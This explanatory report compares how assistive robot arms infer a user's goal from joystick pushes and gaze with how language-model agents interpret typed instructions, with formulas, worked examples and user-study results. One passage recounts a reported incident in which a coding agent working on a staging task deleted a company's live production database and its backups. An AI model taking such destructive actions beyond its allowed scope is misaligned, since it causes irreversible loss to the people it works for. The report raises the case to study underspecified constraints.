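# Goal ambiguity under natural-language instructions: assistive robots and language-model agents compared

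## Two ways of telling an assistant what you want

Goal ambiguity arises when an assistant has received a command but cannot tell which of several things the person wants. Roboticists know the problem well from robot arms that people with motor impairments steer by joystick. A push to the left carries very little information about the person's goal, so the robot has to infer it from the pushes. More recently, people have started giving tasks to programs that run on language models by typing instructions, and a sentence can name the goal outright. Does that remove the ambiguity, or does it reappear elsewhere?

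The answer is not obvious, because the command gets richer but the job usually gets bigger too. A five-word command is enough to pick out one dish on a dinner table, but it would leave most of a job on a company's payment system unspecified.

### Steering an arm with two axes

*Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) describes a person who wants a bite of tofu and has a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm that can move in seven independent ways. The fork in the robot's hand has to move in three directions and rotate in three (roll, pitch and yaw), which is more than the joystick's two axes can cover at once.

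The usual solution to this is modal control, in which the user switches the joystick between modes that each move the arm in only a few of those directions. To get the tofu, the user lines up the fork in the mode for horizontal motion, switches to roll and pitch to turn it for cutting, and switches to height and yaw to push it down. The user then switches back to roll and pitch to bring the fork upright, and to height and yaw again to stab the tofu. One bite takes four mode changes, and Losey and colleagues point out that it would take more if the user had to undo anything.

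People who live with these arms find mode switching tiring. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three daily users for *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, and they complained of "too many mobilizations and too many movements" for something as basic as eating. They often gave up and left the task to a caregiver. They also had to concentrate to remember which mode the arm was in. Forgetting leads to what *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) calls a mode error, where the user gives the correct command in the wrong mode and the robot does something else. A better joystick would not easily solve the problem, because most standard input devices have only two axes, according to *In Time and Space* (2023), and some users steer by sipping and puffing on a tube or through a brain-computer interface. *Point and Go* (2025) still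 describes mode switching as the current standard.

Shared autonomy is a response to this mismatch. It combines the user's input with the robot's own planning to control the robot, and the robot usually infers the user's goal as it goes. If the robot has good evidence that the user wants the tofu, it can do some of the aiming itself.

Some assistive robots treat the user as an "indicator of goals", in the words of Herlant and colleagues. The user picks one item from a fixed list and the robot does the rest. Such systems are easy to operate, but taking control away from users often leaves them less satisfied. *Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm* (2023) suggests this is because people with motor impairments may see the arm less as another agent and more as a tool for regaining self-determination. So the user keeps steering with the joystick, and the robot has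 to infer the goal from the joystick's movements.

The goal set contains the goals that the assistant treats as possible, here perhaps the tofu, the rice and a glass of water. Goal uncertainty is the spread of the assistant's probabilities over that set, given what the user has said or done. A robot that gives each of the three items a probability of one third is as uncertain as it can be, while one that gives the tofu 0.95 has little uncertainty left. The robot updates these probabilities after each push of the stick, in most systems by Bayes' rule.

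A robot can be confident about the wrong goal. If its goal set holds only the tofu and the rice, it may grow very confident about the rice while the user is reaching for the salt. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that shared autonomy with a fixed list of goals can help only if the list contains the true goal. Their robot's goal set changes during the task. Once the user has picked up a sponge, cleaning the plate becomes a likely goal, while putting the sponge in the microwave remains possible but odd.

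### Typing a request

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a written instruction by calling tools in a loop. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe this loop for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another program. A surrounding program, the harness, runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Depending on the settings, a person approves every action or none. Many of these actions have real effects, and some cannot be undone.

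Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an everyday case in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. The checkout of an online service keeps timing out, and the user types "Add a retry module to pay again". The user doesn't have to remember control modes or steer a robot arm. The agent can open the files that handle payments, write the module, run it and hand over the work. In seven words, the user has specified what to build and what it should do, which no sequence of joystick pushes could have done.

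The vocabulary of shared autonomy applies loosely to language-model agents. The robot at the dinner table may store an explicit list of goals with a probability for each, but a language-model agent normally has no such list that anyone could inspect. Its goal set is better understood as all the tasks the instruction could reasonably mean, and its uncertainty shows, if at all, when it asks a question or checks something before going ahead.

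A goal in this setting also has more parts. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent needs to know into the goal itself (the final state and the deliverables), the context (which files, sources or accounts the task concerns) and the constraints (what the agent may do and what it must leave alone). A person who steers a robot arm by hand seldom has to put constraints into words, because they can steer away if the fork gets too close to the glass. Someone who types a one-sentence instruction and leaves has to state the constraints beforehand or hope the agent respects them without being told.

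### Four sources of goal uncertainty

An assistant may be unsure of the goal because the signal is noisy, or because the instruction omits something, implies something without stating it, or differs from what the user wants. A solution to one of these problems may not help with another.

Noise is the classic problem with joystick input. A user who wants the tofu may push the stick a little too far and send the fork towards the rice. Even an accurate push may fit several goals if the tofu and the rice lie in the same direction. More input usually helps, because random errors partly cancel and the paths to the two dishes eventually diverge. Typed text has little noise beyond the occasional typo. Speech has somewhat more, because the software that transcribes it can make mistakes. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a speech recogniser turns the spoken command into text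 before the model that moves the robot arm receives it.

When people call an instruction vague, they usually mean that it leaves something out. For example, a developer tells an agent to delete "the old one" when three items in the project are old. The technical term is underspecification, which means that the instruction fits several actions without specifying which one the user wants. Almost any part of a sentence can be underspecified, even an everyday verb. *AgentAbstain* (2026) mentions "finalize", which may mean saving a document or going ahead with a purchase, and "clear", which may mean archiving notifications or deleting them.

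Huang and colleagues distinguish ambiguous wording from missing information. In one of their tasks, the full request is for a precise line count of a file. The ambiguous version is for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal identifies the file but not what to produce. Both count as omission in this report because the user knows something that the instruction leaves unspecified.

An instruction can also omit limits on what the agent may do. Ji and colleagues recount the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. The instruction did not restrict the agent to that copy, and the agent acted on the live system, deleting the company's production database and its backups.

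An instruction can imply information that it doesn't state. Suppose a user types "delete some of the log files". An agent that deletes every log file has literally obeyed, because deleting all of them includes deleting some. But a person who wanted them all gone would have said "all", so the instruction implies that some should be kept. Linguists use the term implicature for what a listener may infer beyond an utterance's literal meaning, given what a cooperative speaker would have said. People make these inferences routinely without noticing, but an assistant that considers only what the words literally permit will miss them.

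In a departure, the user asks for something that prevents what they want, as in the checkout example. The service's request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the response was lost. A module that pays again after a timeout will therefore charge many customers twice. The user asked for that module but wanted each order paid exactly once, so an agent could understand the request perfectly and still build the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues call what the user wrote the stated requirements, and what the result must satisfy the true requirements.

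The line between omissions and departures is blurry, since this case could also be described as the user leaving out "and charge each order once". A workable test is whether the user could close the gap if asked. The developer who said "the old one" can point to the right item at once. The user with the broken checkout has never looked at the logs, and if the agent asks whether it should pay again, the user will probably say yes. A clarifying question, which the assistant asks to reduce its uncertainty before acting, therefore suits omissions well but may not help with departures unless the agent also shows the user the logs.

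### Two positions

One position holds that an assistant doesn't need to infer users' goals if they can name them in language. On this view, shared autonomy used elaborate guessing to work around a poor input device. The robot had to infer that the user wanted tofu because the user had no way to tell it, whereas a user with language can just say "tofu".

Nielsen (2023), writing about interface design in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, says that users tell AI systems what they want and no longer how to do it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini come to a related view from philosophy in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. People give language agents goals in natural language, and the system stores those goals in a form that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents help with reward misspecification, in which the numerical target a designer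 writes down fails to capture what the designer meant.

The position allows for incomplete instructions, as long as the reader can fill in the rest the way a sensible human helper would. Language models know a great deal about how people live and work, which helps them do this. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes them as letting users control a robot through natural language and applying commonsense knowledge to goals the user has left ambiguous.

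Before today's language models existed, roboticists had already considered having users simply state their goals, for instance by voice. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, give two reasons against it. Many goals lie on a continuum, such as where exactly to put an object down or how large to cut a bite, and no one can state them precisely. Earlier work had also suggested that people and robots collaborate less well when the person must spell everything out. The second reason may be weaker now that talking to a machine is easy, but the first doesn't depend on how well a machine understands speech.

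The other position is that the uncertainty remains but moves elsewhere. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that natural language may be a richer and more natural way to specify goals than an engineer's handwritten objective function, but argues that it still underspecifies them. Nielsen still regards the change in interfaces as fundamental, but his later writing gives a good example of this problem. In *Intent by Discovery*, he notes that "Plan my Chicago trip" is underspecified until the AI also knows the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether it may buy tickets or only prepare options.

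Liu and colleagues take the position furthest, arguing that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence about the true requirements rather than as the objective. Shared autonomy treats a joystick input in much the same way. An instruction is far better evidence, but the agent still has to infer something from it, and some of the information it needs lies outside the sentence. *ACCORD* (2026) likewise treats the agent's surroundings as a source of information about what an underspecified request means. People who hold this view can accept that the word "tofu" is enough to identify the goal at the dinner table. They would add that people who can type ask for more than tofu, and that the set of possible goals grows with what they ask for.

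Both sides accept that a sentence carries more information than a push of the joystick. They disagree about what the sentence leaves unspecified and whether a well-informed reader will reliably infer it. Almost any reader will correctly interpret a request to pass the tofu. To interpret the request about the retry module, however, the reader has to suspect that the payment logs are relevant and then check them.

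## How a robot infers a goal from a joystick or from gaze

When the user at the dinner table pushes the joystick, the robot has to estimate how likely the user is to want each dish and then decide how to move. In most shared-autonomy systems, the designers generally list the possible goals and model how a user with each goal would push the stick. The robot then compares those models with what the user does.

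### From pushes to probabilities

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) developed a widely used version of this method, and *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni) restates it compactly. The robot starts with a set $G$ of possible goals, say a mug and a bowl, and a value function $Q_g$ for each goal $g$. $Q_g(x,u)$ scores the movement $u$ when the arm is in state $x$ and the user wants $g$. The score covers both the movement itself and the rest of the task, assuming the rest goes as well as possible. A push towards the mug scores well if the user wants the mug and badly if the user wants the bowl.

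The scores come from a cost function that the designers write for each goal. Javdani and colleagues used a very simple one, in which the cost per moment is constant until the hand gets within a set distance of the object, then falls linearly to zero. They don't claim that this is the best choice, and designers can also learn a cost function from recordings of people operating the robot. Since a hand can usually grasp an object in several ways, the system calculates a value for each grasp (16 in their example of a ball) and plans its assistance around the best one.

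The next ingredient is a model of the user:

$$p(u \mid x,g) \propto \exp(Q_g(x,u))$$

This model of the user is called noisily optimal, or Boltzmann-rational. It assumes that people who want the mug usually push towards it but sometimes slip, and that slips become exponentially rarer the further they set the user back. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) multiplies $Q_g$ by a sensitivity factor β. The higher β is, the more precise the robot takes the user to be and the stronger the evidence it takes from each push. If β is zero, it learns nothing from the pushes. Aronson and Admoni leave β at 1.

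After each push, the robot updates the probability of every goal by Bayes' rule:

$$p(g \mid u_0,\dots,u_i) = \frac{p(u_i \mid x_i,g)\;p(g \mid u_0,\dots,u_{i-1})}{\sum_{g'} p(u_i \mid x_i,g')\;p(g' \mid u_0,\dots,u_{i-1})}$$

To update the probability that the person wants the mug, the robot multiplies the old probability by the chance that someone who wants the mug would push this way. It then rescales the values for all the possible goals so that they add up to 1. The formula treats each push as independent of the others, given the goal and the arm's position.

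The robot treats only the user's joystick pushes as evidence of the goal, not the arm's path. Javdani and colleagues explain that the robot's own assistance partly determines that path. If the robot drifted towards the mug and counted the drift as evidence for the mug, it would keep raising its own confidence.

### A worked example

Suppose the mug is on the left, the bowl is on the right, and the user can only push left or right. The correct push for a goal has a Q value of 0 and the wrong push has a Q value of −1. Someone who wants the mug then pushes left with probability

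$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

and right with probability 0.27. For someone who wants the bowl, the two numbers swap.

The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each goal. One push to the left raises the probability of the mug to 0.73, a second raises it to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. Each of these pushes multiplies the odds of the mug by e, about 2.7. If the user then slips and pushes right once, the probability falls only slightly, back to 0.88.

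The mug's probability depends heavily on how far apart the Q values are. A single push would raise it to 0.95 if the values differed by 3, but three pushes would raise it only to 0.57 if they differed by 0.1. If the mug and the bowl lie in the same direction, a push towards them has the same value for both goals, so the probability stays at 0.5 however often the user pushes.

### Helping with the most likely goal

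The robot still has to decide what to do with these probabilities. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, have it pick the most likely goal, plan a path there and mix that plan with the user's input:

$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

Here $U$ is where the user's input would take the arm next, $P$ is where the robot's plan would take it, and α is the robot's share of the control. Javdani and colleagues call this approach predict-then-blend. Many older forms of assistance are special cases of it. For example, if a robot takes over as soon as the hand is near an object, α jumps from 0 to 1 at that point.

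Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. One measure of confidence is how near the hand is to the predicted goal:

$$c = \max(0,\,1-d/D)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the goal and $D$ is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. Another measure is the probability of the goal. Designers also have to choose how strongly α responds to confidence. A timid robot helps only a little even when it is confident, and an aggressive one corrects the user heavily even when it is unsure.

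Dragan and Srinivasa tested this choice on eight people who steered a robot arm by moving their own bodies in front of a tracking camera. Participants always had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table, which made prediction hard for a robot that simply assumes the nearest object is the goal. A robot that considers the whole path can do better, because a long detour to the near object may be an almost direct path to the far one. Aggressive assistance was preferable on hard tasks, while opinions were split on easy ones. Dragan and Srinivasa think this explains why earlier experiments disagreed about whether people like autonomy. Users had preferred it in a complex planning problem, where it saved a lot of time, but had preferred manual control for ordinary grasping, where it saved little. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013),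 adds that the right mix of user and robot control also depends on the individual user.

Distance is a crude measure of confidence because it ignores everything the user did earlier. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes measuring how well the most likely goal explains the user's input, and giving the user more control when it explains the input badly. Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the listed goals, so one of them can seem likely even when the user wants something that isn't on the list. The proposed measure guards against this false confidence.

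Blending remains common. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), the robot's share of control also grows with its confidence but never exceeds 0.8, because earlier studies had found that users want to stay in control and be able to correct the robot. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) points out that users usually can't see the robot's probabilities, so they may not know why it is pulling in a particular direction. The paper presents two displays to help with this. The simpler one draws a box around the object the robot currently predicts, and the fuller one labels every candidate with its confidence score.

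### Helping with every goal at once

Predict-then-blend discards everything except the most likely goal. On a crowded table, where the leading object may have a probability of only 0.3, the robot either helps very little or risks helping with the wrong thing. Javdani and colleagues instead have the robot weigh each possible movement $a$ by how good it would be for every goal:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(x,a)$$

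Suppose the robot in the mug and bowl example can also move straight forward, which the user's stick doesn't allow. Suppose also that moving forward is nearly as good as moving directly to either object, with a Q value of −0.2 for both objects. The table gives the probability-weighted value of each movement after each push. It keeps the Q values fixed for simplicity, although in a real system they change as the arm moves.

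| Pushes to the left | Probability of the mug | Value of moving left | Value of moving right | Value of moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.27 | −0.73 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.12 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.95 | −0.20 |

The robot moves forward before the user has touched the stick and keeps going forward after the first push. It turns left only after the second. A predict-then-blend robot whose share of control depends on how much more likely one goal is than the other would do nothing at the start, because both goals are equally likely. If no movement suits both goals, however, the two approaches behave in much the same way. Javdani and colleagues show this for a hand exactly between two objects, where their robot's assistance starts at zero and grows steadily as one object becomes more likely to be the goal.

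The method is called hindsight optimisation because the robot plans as if it will learn the user's goal at the very next step. Formally, the robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the situation (here, the user's goal) is hidden. An exact solution would account for everything the robot might learn from later pushes, which is generally too much to compute. With the shortcut, the robot only needs the value of each movement for each goal, and it can calculate those values separately.

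This shortcut also means the robot never acts to learn the user's goal. Suppose a small detour would put the robot's hand between the mug and the bowl, where the user's next push on the joystick would reveal which one they want. A robot that planned further ahead might take the detour. The shortcut assumes the goal is about to become known anyway, so the detour looks like extra movement with no benefit.

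Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because users push the joystick all the time, which gives the robot information without it having to seek any. They also expect that people would be frustrated by a robot that treated them as a source of answers. Other researchers have built robots that do seek informative input.

### Faster, but not better liked

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with predict-then-blend in a study of ten participants, all with experience in robotics. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table, and each participant picked up each object once with each system. One joystick moved the robot's hand horizontally, another moved it up and down, and a button closed it. Half of the participants started with one system and half with the other.

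The participants finished significantly faster with hindsight optimisation (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The authors had also expected participants to prefer it, but found no evidence that they did. Participants rated whether they would like to use each system on a scale from 1 to 7, giving predict-then-blend an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (prefer predict-then-blend) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with ten people, but both favoured predict-then-blend.

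Participants knew that hindsight optimisation was faster, but they reported feeling more in control with predict-then-blend. One participant got quicker with hindsight optimisation but still disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own. Another disliked it at first but came to prefer it slightly with practice.

The recorded movements help explain the split. Some of the people who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. One of them gave no input along one of the three axes because the robot was already moving the right way. People who preferred predict-then-blend often pushed against the robot. In the plotted example, the user sometimes did this even where knowing the goal would not have changed the robot's movement. The user wanted the same object but a different way of getting there, so a better guess about the goal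 would not have fixed the problem.

The study tested a limited version of predict-then-blend that measured confidence by distance, so it gave no help from the starting position, while hindsight optimisation helped from the first moment. A version that used the goal probabilities instead might have narrowed the gap in speed.

### Why a good user is easy to help

A joystick push may give the robot no information about the user's goal just when the robot needs it. Aronson and Admoni show that this seldom matters if the user is noisily optimal. They start with a robot that moves on a flat surface towards one of two goals, one to the upper right and the other to the lower right.

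At the far left, moving right is best whichever goal the user wants, so the user's push doesn't reveal the goal, but the robot doesn't need to identify it yet. Close to the goals, the robot has to go up or down, and the user's push up or down reveals which goal they want. In between, the best movement is already diagonal, but if the user keeps pushing right, the robot can't tell which diagonal to take. An early prediction of the goal helps only in this middle stretch.

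A noisily optimal user would tend to push diagonally there, because the diagonal has the higher value. Aronson and Admoni turn this into a result about regret, which is how much worse the robot's action is than the best action for the user's true goal. Let $R_{\min}$ be the regret of the least bad mistake, $R_{\max}$ the regret of the worst one, and $|A|$ the number of available actions. Once $R_{\min}$ is large enough,

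$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \frac{R_{\max}}{1+\dfrac{\exp(R_{\min})}{|A|-1}}$$

and the expected regret goes to zero as $R_{\min}$ grows.

The proof has two steps. When the best action matters enough, the robot takes that action every time the user's push indicates it, because what the robot would lose by choosing anything else outweighs the remaining chance that the user has the other goal. Regret can then arise only when the user gives some other push. Under the user model, the chance of that is at most

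$$\frac{(|A|-1)\exp(-R_{\min})}{1+(|A|-1)\exp(-R_{\min})}$$

and multiplying it by the worst possible regret gives the bound.

In the example with the mug and the bowl, there are two actions and only one possible mistake, with regret $R$, so the bound becomes $R/(1+e^R)$. For $R=1$ it is 0.27, which is the chance of a wrong push times its regret of 1. For $R=5$ it is 0.03, and for $R=10$ it is 0.0005. Across these three values the mistake gets worse, but the user makes it so much less often that the expected loss shrinks. The bound rises when more actions allow more mistakes. With ten possible mistakes that each have a regret of 5, it is 0.32.

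The proof assumes two goals and a finite set of actions. It also requires the severity of the worst mistake to grow less than exponentially with that of the mildest, which holds if all the stakes rise in proportion. But the proof depends most on its user model, in which people become exponentially more accurate as accuracy matters more. That is a strong assumption about someone with a tremor, whose hand may slip just as often next to a full glass as next to an empty one. Aronson and Admoni acknowledge that the guarantee disappears if users act randomly or by mistake.

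### How modal control hides the goal

The guarantee can also fail when the user makes no mistakes. The proof requires that the user can indicate the best action, but modal control often makes this impossible because the best action may combine directions that belong to different modes.

In the middle stretch of the flat-surface example, the best movement is diagonal. If the joystick accepts pushes along only one axis at a time, the best available push is straight to the right for both goals. The user is now acting optimally, but the robot learns nothing about the goal. In terms of the proof, the chance that the user fails to indicate the best action is 1, however much is at stake.

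The same thing happens during a meal. While the user lowers the fork in the mode for height, the joystick pushes don't indicate whether the user wants the tofu or the rice next. The robot therefore can't start moving the fork sideways toward the right food until the user changes modes. Aronson and Admoni conclude that in such cases the robot needs another source of information about the goal.

### Adding the user's gaze

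Gaze can help a robot infer a person's goal because people tend to look at an object before they reach for it. In a study of sandwich-making that Aronson and Admoni cite, people looked at the target in 87% of their reaching movements. Gaze is less informative when people operate a robot, since they spend much of their time watching the robot and can finish a task without looking at the goal.

Aronson and Admoni designed a task to match the difficult middle part. A robot hand started midway between two cups whose handles pointed in different directions. Users generally began by moving the hand forward and tilting it to face the cups, which they had to do for either cup. Later, they moved it sideways and rolled it to fit one of the handles. Because users could control only one axis at a time, their early joystick inputs didn't show which cup they wanted. A robot given the goal in advance could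 have started the sideways movement and the roll immediately.

Twelve people took part from home during the pandemic, watching the robot through a fixed camera and using a joystick and a screen-mounted eye tracker. Each did four recorded trials with assistance based on the joystick alone, four with assistance based on gaze alone and four with assistance based on both. The researchers wanted people to look around naturally rather than steer with their eyes on purpose. This mostly worked, as eight of the twelve never noticed that any version of the system responded to where they looked.

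The system divided the eye-tracking data into fixations, periods in which the eyes rest on one thing, and matched each fixation to the nearest object on the screen. A statistical model trained on earlier recordings then turned the sequence of fixations into a probability for each cup. The system combined gaze and joystick by multiplying the two probabilities for each cup and rescaling the results. If the left cup's probability is 0.9 from gaze and still 0.5 from the joystick, the combined probability is 0.9. If it is 0.9 from gaze and 0.1 from the joystick, the combined probability is 0.5.

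The probability of the correct cup inferred from the joystick rose smoothly over a trial, while the probability inferred from gaze usually stayed near 0.5 until the user first looked at one of the cups, then jumped close to 1. In 21 of the 47 trials that combined both signals, gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds, roughly the period in which the joystick pushes were the same for both cups. Gaze gave a later prediction in 9 trials and none in the other 17.

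Trials with an early gaze prediction were significantly shorter than trials with the joystick alone and took less joystick input. The robot also started moving sideways earlier in these trials, but its forward movement was no different. The analysis predicts this pattern because knowing the goal changes the best sideways movement but not the best forward movement.

The researchers sorted the trials by when people happened to look at a cup, so early-gaze trials may have been faster for another reason, such as the participant being more practised or attentive. The difference between the sideways and forward movements makes it more plausible that the prediction itself helped. Over all the trials, though, adding gaze to the joystick did not improve speed, effort or the participants' ratings. Early gaze may have been too rare to affect the overall results, and Aronson and Admoni suspect that misleading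 gaze cancelled some of the benefit.

With gaze alone, trials took significantly longer than with the joystick alone or with both signals, and participants generally rated it lowest. In 33 of 95 trials, the participant never looked at either cup in a way that indicated a goal. They may have remembered where the cups were or seen them from the corner of an eye. In those trials, the robot helped with the movements that were the same for both cups and left the rest to the user.

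Wrong predictions were harder to deal with. If a participant glanced at the wrong cup, the robot headed for it. To steer away without knocking it over, the participant had to watch the hand and that cup, and the robot took this as further evidence that the cup was the goal. Even pushing the stick fully towards the other cup didn't correct the prediction. One participant compared the experience to holding on to "a slimy eel", and some gave up and took the cup the robot was heading for.

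These results came from conditions fairly favorable to gaze. There were only two cups, and because the camera view was fixed, the system didn't have to handle head movements or work out where someone was looking in three dimensions. Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze for an early guess and ignoring it as soon as the joystick becomes informative.

### What the method takes for granted

All of these systems have to know the possible goals in advance, though the list can change. Aronson and Short tested assistance in a computer game in which players popped bubbles that kept appearing and disappearing. When a fourth bubble joined three others, the program gave it a probability of one quarter and lowered the probabilities of the rest. But the program had created the bubbles and always knew where they were. In a kitchen, a robot has to recognise the objects and also work out what someone might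 want to do with them. Aronson and Admoni describe the known list of goals as a standard assumption and a significant gap between experiments and everyday use. Fu and colleagues' robot, which has a changing set of goals, is one attempt to close that gap.

The method also assumes that people push the stick as if the robot weren't helping. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge this, but some participants in their own study changed how they steered once they saw what the robot would do, which gives reason to doubt the assumption. Aronson and Short tested it with 24 people, mostly students, who played the bubble game with no assistance, with an equal mix of their own input and the robot's, and with the robot in full control of the movement. In the last case, the players' key presses only affected which bubble the program took to be the goal.

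More assistance led to more popped bubbles and changed how people played. With the equal mix, many of them stopped aiming at single bubbles and steered towards clusters, leaving the details to the assistance. This is a sensible way to use such a system, but the user model's goals don't include clusters, so it treats the push as an attempt to reach one bubble. In a second experiment, people picked up a cup with a robot whose assistance deliberately pulled towards the wrong places. They managed it by pushing against the pull, so their input no longer matched what they would have done without assistance.

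Finally, the formulas assume that the user has a goal, knows what it is and keeps it. In Javdani and colleagues' model, the goal stays fixed while the arm's position changes from step to step. Someone who pushes left three times and then decides on the bowl has to push right three times to bring the probabilities back to even, and three more times to raise the bowl's probability to 0.95. Someone else might move the arm towards the table before deciding what to pick up. The robot will still calculate a probability for each object, and after a few pushes it may already be helping with the mug, even though the user hasn't chosen a goal.

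## How much goal uncertainty an instruction removes

A language-model agent gets more evidence from one sentence than a robot gets from a push of a joystick, but it starts with many more possible goals. The two systems are easier to compare if starting uncertainty and evidence are measured in the same unit.

### Counting uncertainty in bits

That unit is the bit. By the standard definition, which *Interactive Inference* (2025) applies to human-computer interaction, a message with probability $P$ carries $-\log_2 P$ bits of information, so less likely messages carry more. Learning that the user wants a goal with a probability of one half gives one bit, and learning that they want a goal with a probability of one eighth gives three. The entropy $H(G)$ of the goal set is the average over all the goals:

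$$H(G) = -\sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 p(g)$$

If $U$ is the user's command, which may be a push, a glance or a sentence, then

$$H(G \mid U) = H(G) - I(G;U)$$

Here $H(G)$ is the uncertainty about the goal before the command, $I(G;U)$ is how much of it the command removes on average, and $H(G \mid U)$ is the uncertainty that remains.

In the earlier example with the mug and the bowl, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty. The first push to the left raises the mug's probability to 0.73, which leaves 0.84 bits, a reduction of only 0.16. After three pushes to the left, 0.28 bits remain. If the user then slips and pushes right, uncertainty rises to 0.53 bits. A single command can therefore make the robot less certain, although commands can't do so on average. Saying "the mug" would remove the whole bit at once.

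If a person is equally likely to want any of eight objects, a robot has three bits of uncertainty about the goal, and an instruction that names the object removes all three bits. For comparison, suppose someone types "Send the March sales report to the team" to a language-model agent. The numbers in the table below are invented, and the options within each row are equally likely.

| Open choice | Options | Bits | Settled by the instruction? |
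|---|---|---|---|
| What to do | 16 | 4 | Yes |
| Which file | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| Which group of colleagues "the team" means | 4 | 2 | No |
| Whether to attach the file or send a link | 2 | 1 | No |
| Whether to remove customers' names first | 2 | 1 | No |

The agent starts with 11 bits of uncertainty about the goal, or 2,048 combinations of choices. The instruction removes 7 bits, more than twice as many as the user at the table could convey by naming an object. But 4 bits remain, or 16 combinations, so the agent is less certain after the instruction than the robot was before the user did anything.

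The bits in the table add up only because the choices are independent. Background knowledge lowers $H(G)$ before the user gives an instruction. If the agent knows that the company always sends reports as links, that choice contributes no bits. If it knows that the company removes customers' names nine times out of ten, that choice contributes only 0.47 bits. An agent that knows the company well therefore needs less information from the instruction, which is how this accounting represents the argument that a well-informed reader can fill in what a sentence omits.

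The total also depends on how finely someone divides the job. Counting the email's greeting and the time of sending as open choices would raise it well above 11 bits, though the user may not care about either. Nobody has a complete list of possible goals for a real agent, so any figure for $H(G)$ depends on which ones someone chose to count.

### Uncertainty that costs nothing

The last two choices in the table each account for one bit, but they don't matter equally. Sending a link instead of an attachment is a small nuisance at most, while sending customers' names to the wrong people could be a serious breach of privacy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, not how much harm a wrong guess would do.

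The value functions from shared autonomy can supply the missing part. Learning the goal before acting is worth

$$\sum_g p(g)\max_a Q_g(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(a)$$

where the first term is how well the assistant would do if it knew the goal, and the second is how well it can do without knowing. Before the first push in the mug and bowl example, the robot's best choice is to move forward, with a value of −0.2, while a robot that knew the goal could get 0. Knowing the goal is therefore worth 0.2. After three pushes to the left it is worth only 0.05. If moving forward were just as good as moving directly to either object, knowing the goal would be worth nothing at that point, even though a full bit of uncertainty remained.

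An agent with little uncertainty left can still face a larger expected loss than one with more. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is working on a test copy of a database and not on the live one, which leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty. If deleting the live database would mean a loss of 1,000 units, going ahead has an expected loss of 10. An agent guessing between a link and an attachment, each equally likely, has a full bit of uncertainty, but if a wrong guess loses one unit, the expected loss is only 0.5.

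### How fast each channel is

Researchers have measured how many bits per second people can transmit through different kinds of input. MacKenzie, Kauppinen and Silfverberg (2001), in *Accuracy Measures for Evaluating Computer Pointing Devices*, had twelve people select circles on a screen with a mouse, a trackball, a joystick and a touchpad. They calculated a rate called throughput:

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{\log_2(D/W_e + 1)}{MT}$$

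$D$ is the distance to the target and $MT$ is the movement time. $W_e$ is the effective width of the target, which depends on how widely people's selections scatter. Throughput is high when people cover a long distance quickly and land in a small area. The joystick had the lowest throughput, at 1.8 bits per second, and the mouse had the highest, at 4.9. In *ISO 9241-9 Evaluation of Video Game Controllers*, Natapov, Castellucci and MacKenzie (2009) found a similar gap with fifteen people, who reached 1.48 bits per second with a game controller's analogue stick and 3.78 with a mouse.

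Gaze can come close to the mouse in throughput. In *Evaluating Eye Tracking with ISO 9241*, Zhang and MacKenzie (2007) measured 3.78 bits per second when sixteen people looked at a target and pressed the space bar, compared with 4.68 for the mouse. Throughput was lower when people selected the target by looking at it for half a second or more.

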